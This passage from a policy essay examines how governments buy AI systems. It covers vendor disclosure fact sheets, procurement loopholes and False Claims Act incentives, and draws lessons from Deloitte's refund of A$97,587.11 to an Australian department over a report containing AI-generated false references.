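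In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (April 2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed fact sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers separately scored the sheets from 1 to 3 on a published transparency rubric, then settled their disagreements. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 sheets earning the top score. They did worse on training data, where 22 sheets earned the lowest score. Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no figure.

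The table gives some of the vendors' answers, with questions that an agency could ask in response.

| What the vendor wrote | What the agency could ask |
|---|---|
| "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | Who wrote the test questions, and what did the wrong answers have in common? |
| "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", as a measure of performance | How many of the faster reports contained errors? |
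| Trained on "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet" | Did the data include anything like our own cases? |
| A "mandatory human review process" to manage bias | How long does a reviewer spend on each case, and how often does the reviewer overrule the system? |

Some of the vagueness came from vendors using the sheets to sell their products. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of the sheets, so a customer may first learn about a product from its sheet. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet, and another promised to "revolutionize government operations".

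Vendors also worried about public-records laws, and one warned that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Others could not answer because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it had used.

A penalty for vague answers would therefore solve only part of the problem, because it would not help vendors that lack the information and might make those that have it more cautious. One agency official got a useful, if imperfect, answer from a vendor that trusted the agency not to treat the question as a "gotcha".

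The study may overstate how much vendors in general disclose, because these vendors had chosen to join a group that promotes disclosure. But some may tell customers more in private than they would put in a public document.

Kuehnert and colleagues advise officials to use fact sheets to start a conversation, then rely on audits, pilots or tests to judge the product. They also suggest that governments share their experiences with each other. That advice seems right, though narrower questions would help too. An agency buying benefits-screening software could ask how many eligible applicants the vendor tested it on and how many it wrongly rejected. A vendor worried about competitors could demonstrate the test privately.

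Disclosure helps only if someone at the agency wants the information. A city finance specialist told the researchers, "We don't want to get technical." Officials can judge a wrongful-rejection rate without knowing how the model works, but they will not get that rate from a sales pitch about saving time.

### Why vendors' standard terms prevail

For many purchases, a city never gets the chance to ask these questions. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Employees could often buy cheap AI tools with a government purchasing card, without a competition or a negotiated contract, so the city accepted the vendor's standard terms. Cities that joined another government's existing contract often could not add their own terms either.

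Price limits like these work less well for AI than for office supplies, because even a cheap or free AI tool can do damage. One city's pilot of a generative AI tool cost only $5, and in another city an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information.

Even when cities asked, vendors often refused. Some would not provide accuracy figures for different demographic groups or let cities opt out of new AI features in software the cities already used. In one chatbot purchase, a participant said the risk of wrong answers was "not part of the conversation".

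Whether a purchase went ahead depended partly on the city's own rules. One city required an AI review before any purchase, and its IT director turned down a vendor that called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards. Refusing to buy is probably the most practical way for a small buyer to penalize a vendor that won't answer its questions, provided another vendor can do the job.

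### Triple damages under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. The penalty is three times the government's damages, plus fines. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge, so a vendor cannot protect itself by never checking what it certifies. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and typically receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

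Suppose the screening vendor certifies that an independent laboratory has tested its software, when nobody has. The agency pays $2 million for a product it would otherwise have rejected. If a court treats the whole price as the government's loss, the vendor owes $6 million plus fines. The $6 million is 12 times the most the vendor would owe in decommissioning costs under the General Services Administration's clause for an order of the same size. An engineer who exposes the lie could receive between $900,000 and $1.8 million.

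The reward matters as much as the damages, because an engineer may know about a missing test that no government auditor would ever discover.

False Claims Act settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, the highest annual total in the Act's history, according to the US Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Fox Rothschild's *DOJ's 2025 FCA Statistics* (2026) gives the previous year's total as $2.9 billion, less than half as much. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 lawsuits in fiscal year 2025, and whistleblower cases accounted for over $5.3 billion of the 2025 total.

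Most of the money, over $5.7 billion, came from health care. Cybersecurity settlements were just over $52 million, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is less than 1% of the total, but three times the previous year's amount. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) says enforcement places particular emphasis on contractors that knowingly misrepresent their compliance with cybersecurity requirements.

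In cybersecurity, as in AI safety, vendors promise safeguards that customers cannot easily see. But a security rule may require something definite, such as encrypting stored data, and investigators can find out whether the vendor did it. Accuracy terms in AI contracts are usually looser. A vendor that promises "reasonable efforts" to make its model accurate, as in the General Services Administration's clause, will rarely be lying. Kuehnert and colleagues note that agencies often rely on outside certifications for security, but that no comparable ones exist for bias or a model's behaviour.

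The Act could still help enforce that clause's notice requirements. A vendor that hides a reportable change and keeps sending invoices might face a false-claims suit, though the government would have to show that the vendor knew about the change and that it mattered to payment.

### Honest reports or vaguer promises?

A vendor can protect itself from triple damages by making sure that its statements are true, or by saying less. A cautious lawyer might well advise it to claim "high accuracy" rather than state that its software wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of eligible applicants, because the vaguer claim is much harder to prove false.

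The recovery totals do not show which response is more common, because they include neither honest reports nor promises vendors chose not to make. The fact sheets suggest that vagueness also has other causes. Vendors had much less at risk there and still gave poor answers, though legal exposure was one of their concerns.

An agency can limit this problem by putting the number in the contract itself. The vendor then has to meet the standard, decline the work, or lie and risk penalties under the Act. Some vendors will decline or charge more, so the agency should reserve such terms for systems that can do serious harm.

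The Justice Department also reduces fines or the damages multiple for companies that report their own misconduct, cooperate and fix the problem. In the example, a reduction from triple to double damages would lower the vendor's payment from $6 million to $4 million if it reported the lie. If it stayed silent, it would pay the $6 million only if somebody else exposed the lie, so reporting would be cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure were above two-thirds.

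A credit of that size will mainly attract companies that already expect an employee to report them. A larger credit would lead more companies to confess, but it would also make the original lie less costly. Vendors also cannot be sure beforehand how much credit they will get, which makes confessing harder to justify to shareholders.

### Deloitte's partial refund in Australia

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system it uses to penalise unemployed people who miss required activities. The department wanted to know whether the software followed the law. CFO Dive puts the original value of the contract at about A$440,000.

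Deloitte disclosed one use of AI in advance. It proposed analysing the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT, explained the risks, and got the department's consent. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) later acknowledged a second use. Just before issuing the report, its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and complete and format citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

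The final report was dated July 4, 2025. On August 22, a journalist asked the employment department about several sources, including two books whose supposed author had confirmed that they did not exist. The department's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, sent the questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer that day (*Urgent response requested*, 2025).

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had explained the cause of the errors to the employment department. Rishniw replied that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never told her department that AI was responsible. She asked it to correct the record and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's original value. The department later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000.

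Deloitte corrected the citations and the case summary but stood by its findings and recommendations. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

The refund was simple compared with Indiana's ten years of litigation against IBM. Rishniw demanded the money 17 days after the journalist's question. She argued that the final payment had depended on a report that met professional standards, so she could ask for a specific sum without calculating the department's losses. She also argued that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

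The instalment was probably large enough to justify better checking. If looking up every reference had cost A$5,000, it would have been worth doing if the chance of losing the instalment was above about 5%. Scholars are quite likely to notice when a published report credits them with books they never wrote. The failure therefore looks more like poor supervision than a calculated gamble, and a bigger penalty might not have prevented it.

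The earlier disclosure did not help because it covered a different task. The department had considered the risks of using AI to analyse code, but the known errors were in the references and in the summary of a court case.

### What governments changed

The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* records that the government published model AI clauses for this kind of work in March 2025, three months after Deloitte's contract began. After the refund, officials added similar terms to the standard documents for hiring consultants.

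An agency using the order template in the Australian Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025) either forbids AI or approves specific tools for specific purposes. A vendor with approval must check the output, keep detailed records and provide them on request, and it remains fully responsible for the work. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* sets early 2026 as the target for adding AI terms to other federal contracts.

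Under these terms, Deloitte would have needed approval to use AI on the citations, and the department could have asked for Deloitte's records instead of arguing about the cause. But Deloitte's staff had already reviewed the output, so a contractual duty to check it might not have caught the errors. The AI terms do not require a vendor to report mistakes it finds later, and they set no refund. They explicitly let the agency terminate immediately only if the vendor uses banned tools, such as those made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

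A spot check of the references before the final payment would also help. If one in ten is false, an official who looks up 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false reference.

Agencies may also be reluctant to ban AI altogether. The Australian Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) tells agencies to consider that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive.

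CKOM reports that the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador found false citations in two reports, one of them by Deloitte Canada. Bidders there must now say whether they plan to use AI, and the province can audit how they use it.

In October 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) described another dispute, in which Western Australia wants some of its money back for a university report with fake references and wrong sums. If Deloitte prepared that report after the 2025 refund, losing A$97,000 did not improve its checks enough.

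### When a duty to disclose works

A vendor needs to know exactly what it must report. The "Significant Events" clause in Deloitte's agreement depended partly on whether something could have a material adverse impact, and Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it believed the errors could not. The General Services Administration's 72-hour and seven-day notices also leave vendors room to argue about what is material. A contract for screening software could instead require a report within three days whenever a monthly recheck finds that the system wrongly rejected more than 2% of eligible applicants.

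The buyer also needs someone who can find what the vendor leaves out. Academics were able to do this for the Australian report because its references were public. Nobody outside the agency can read thousands of benefit files, so the agency's own caseworkers would have to recheck a sample. Whistleblower rewards help expose problems that only the vendor's staff know about, such as a test that was never run.

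Finally, as in the worked model, reporting a fault has to cost the vendor less than hiding it. In a $2 million-a-year contract, the agency could charge $100,000 for a fault that the vendor reports on time and reclaim the whole year's fee for one that the vendor hides. Hiding a fault would save the vendor money only if the chance of discovery were below 5%. The larger penalty would fit within the usual liability limit of 12 months' fees, so a vendor might accept it. But a $100,000 charge would do little to prevent faults, so the agency would still need acceptance tests and an error limit.
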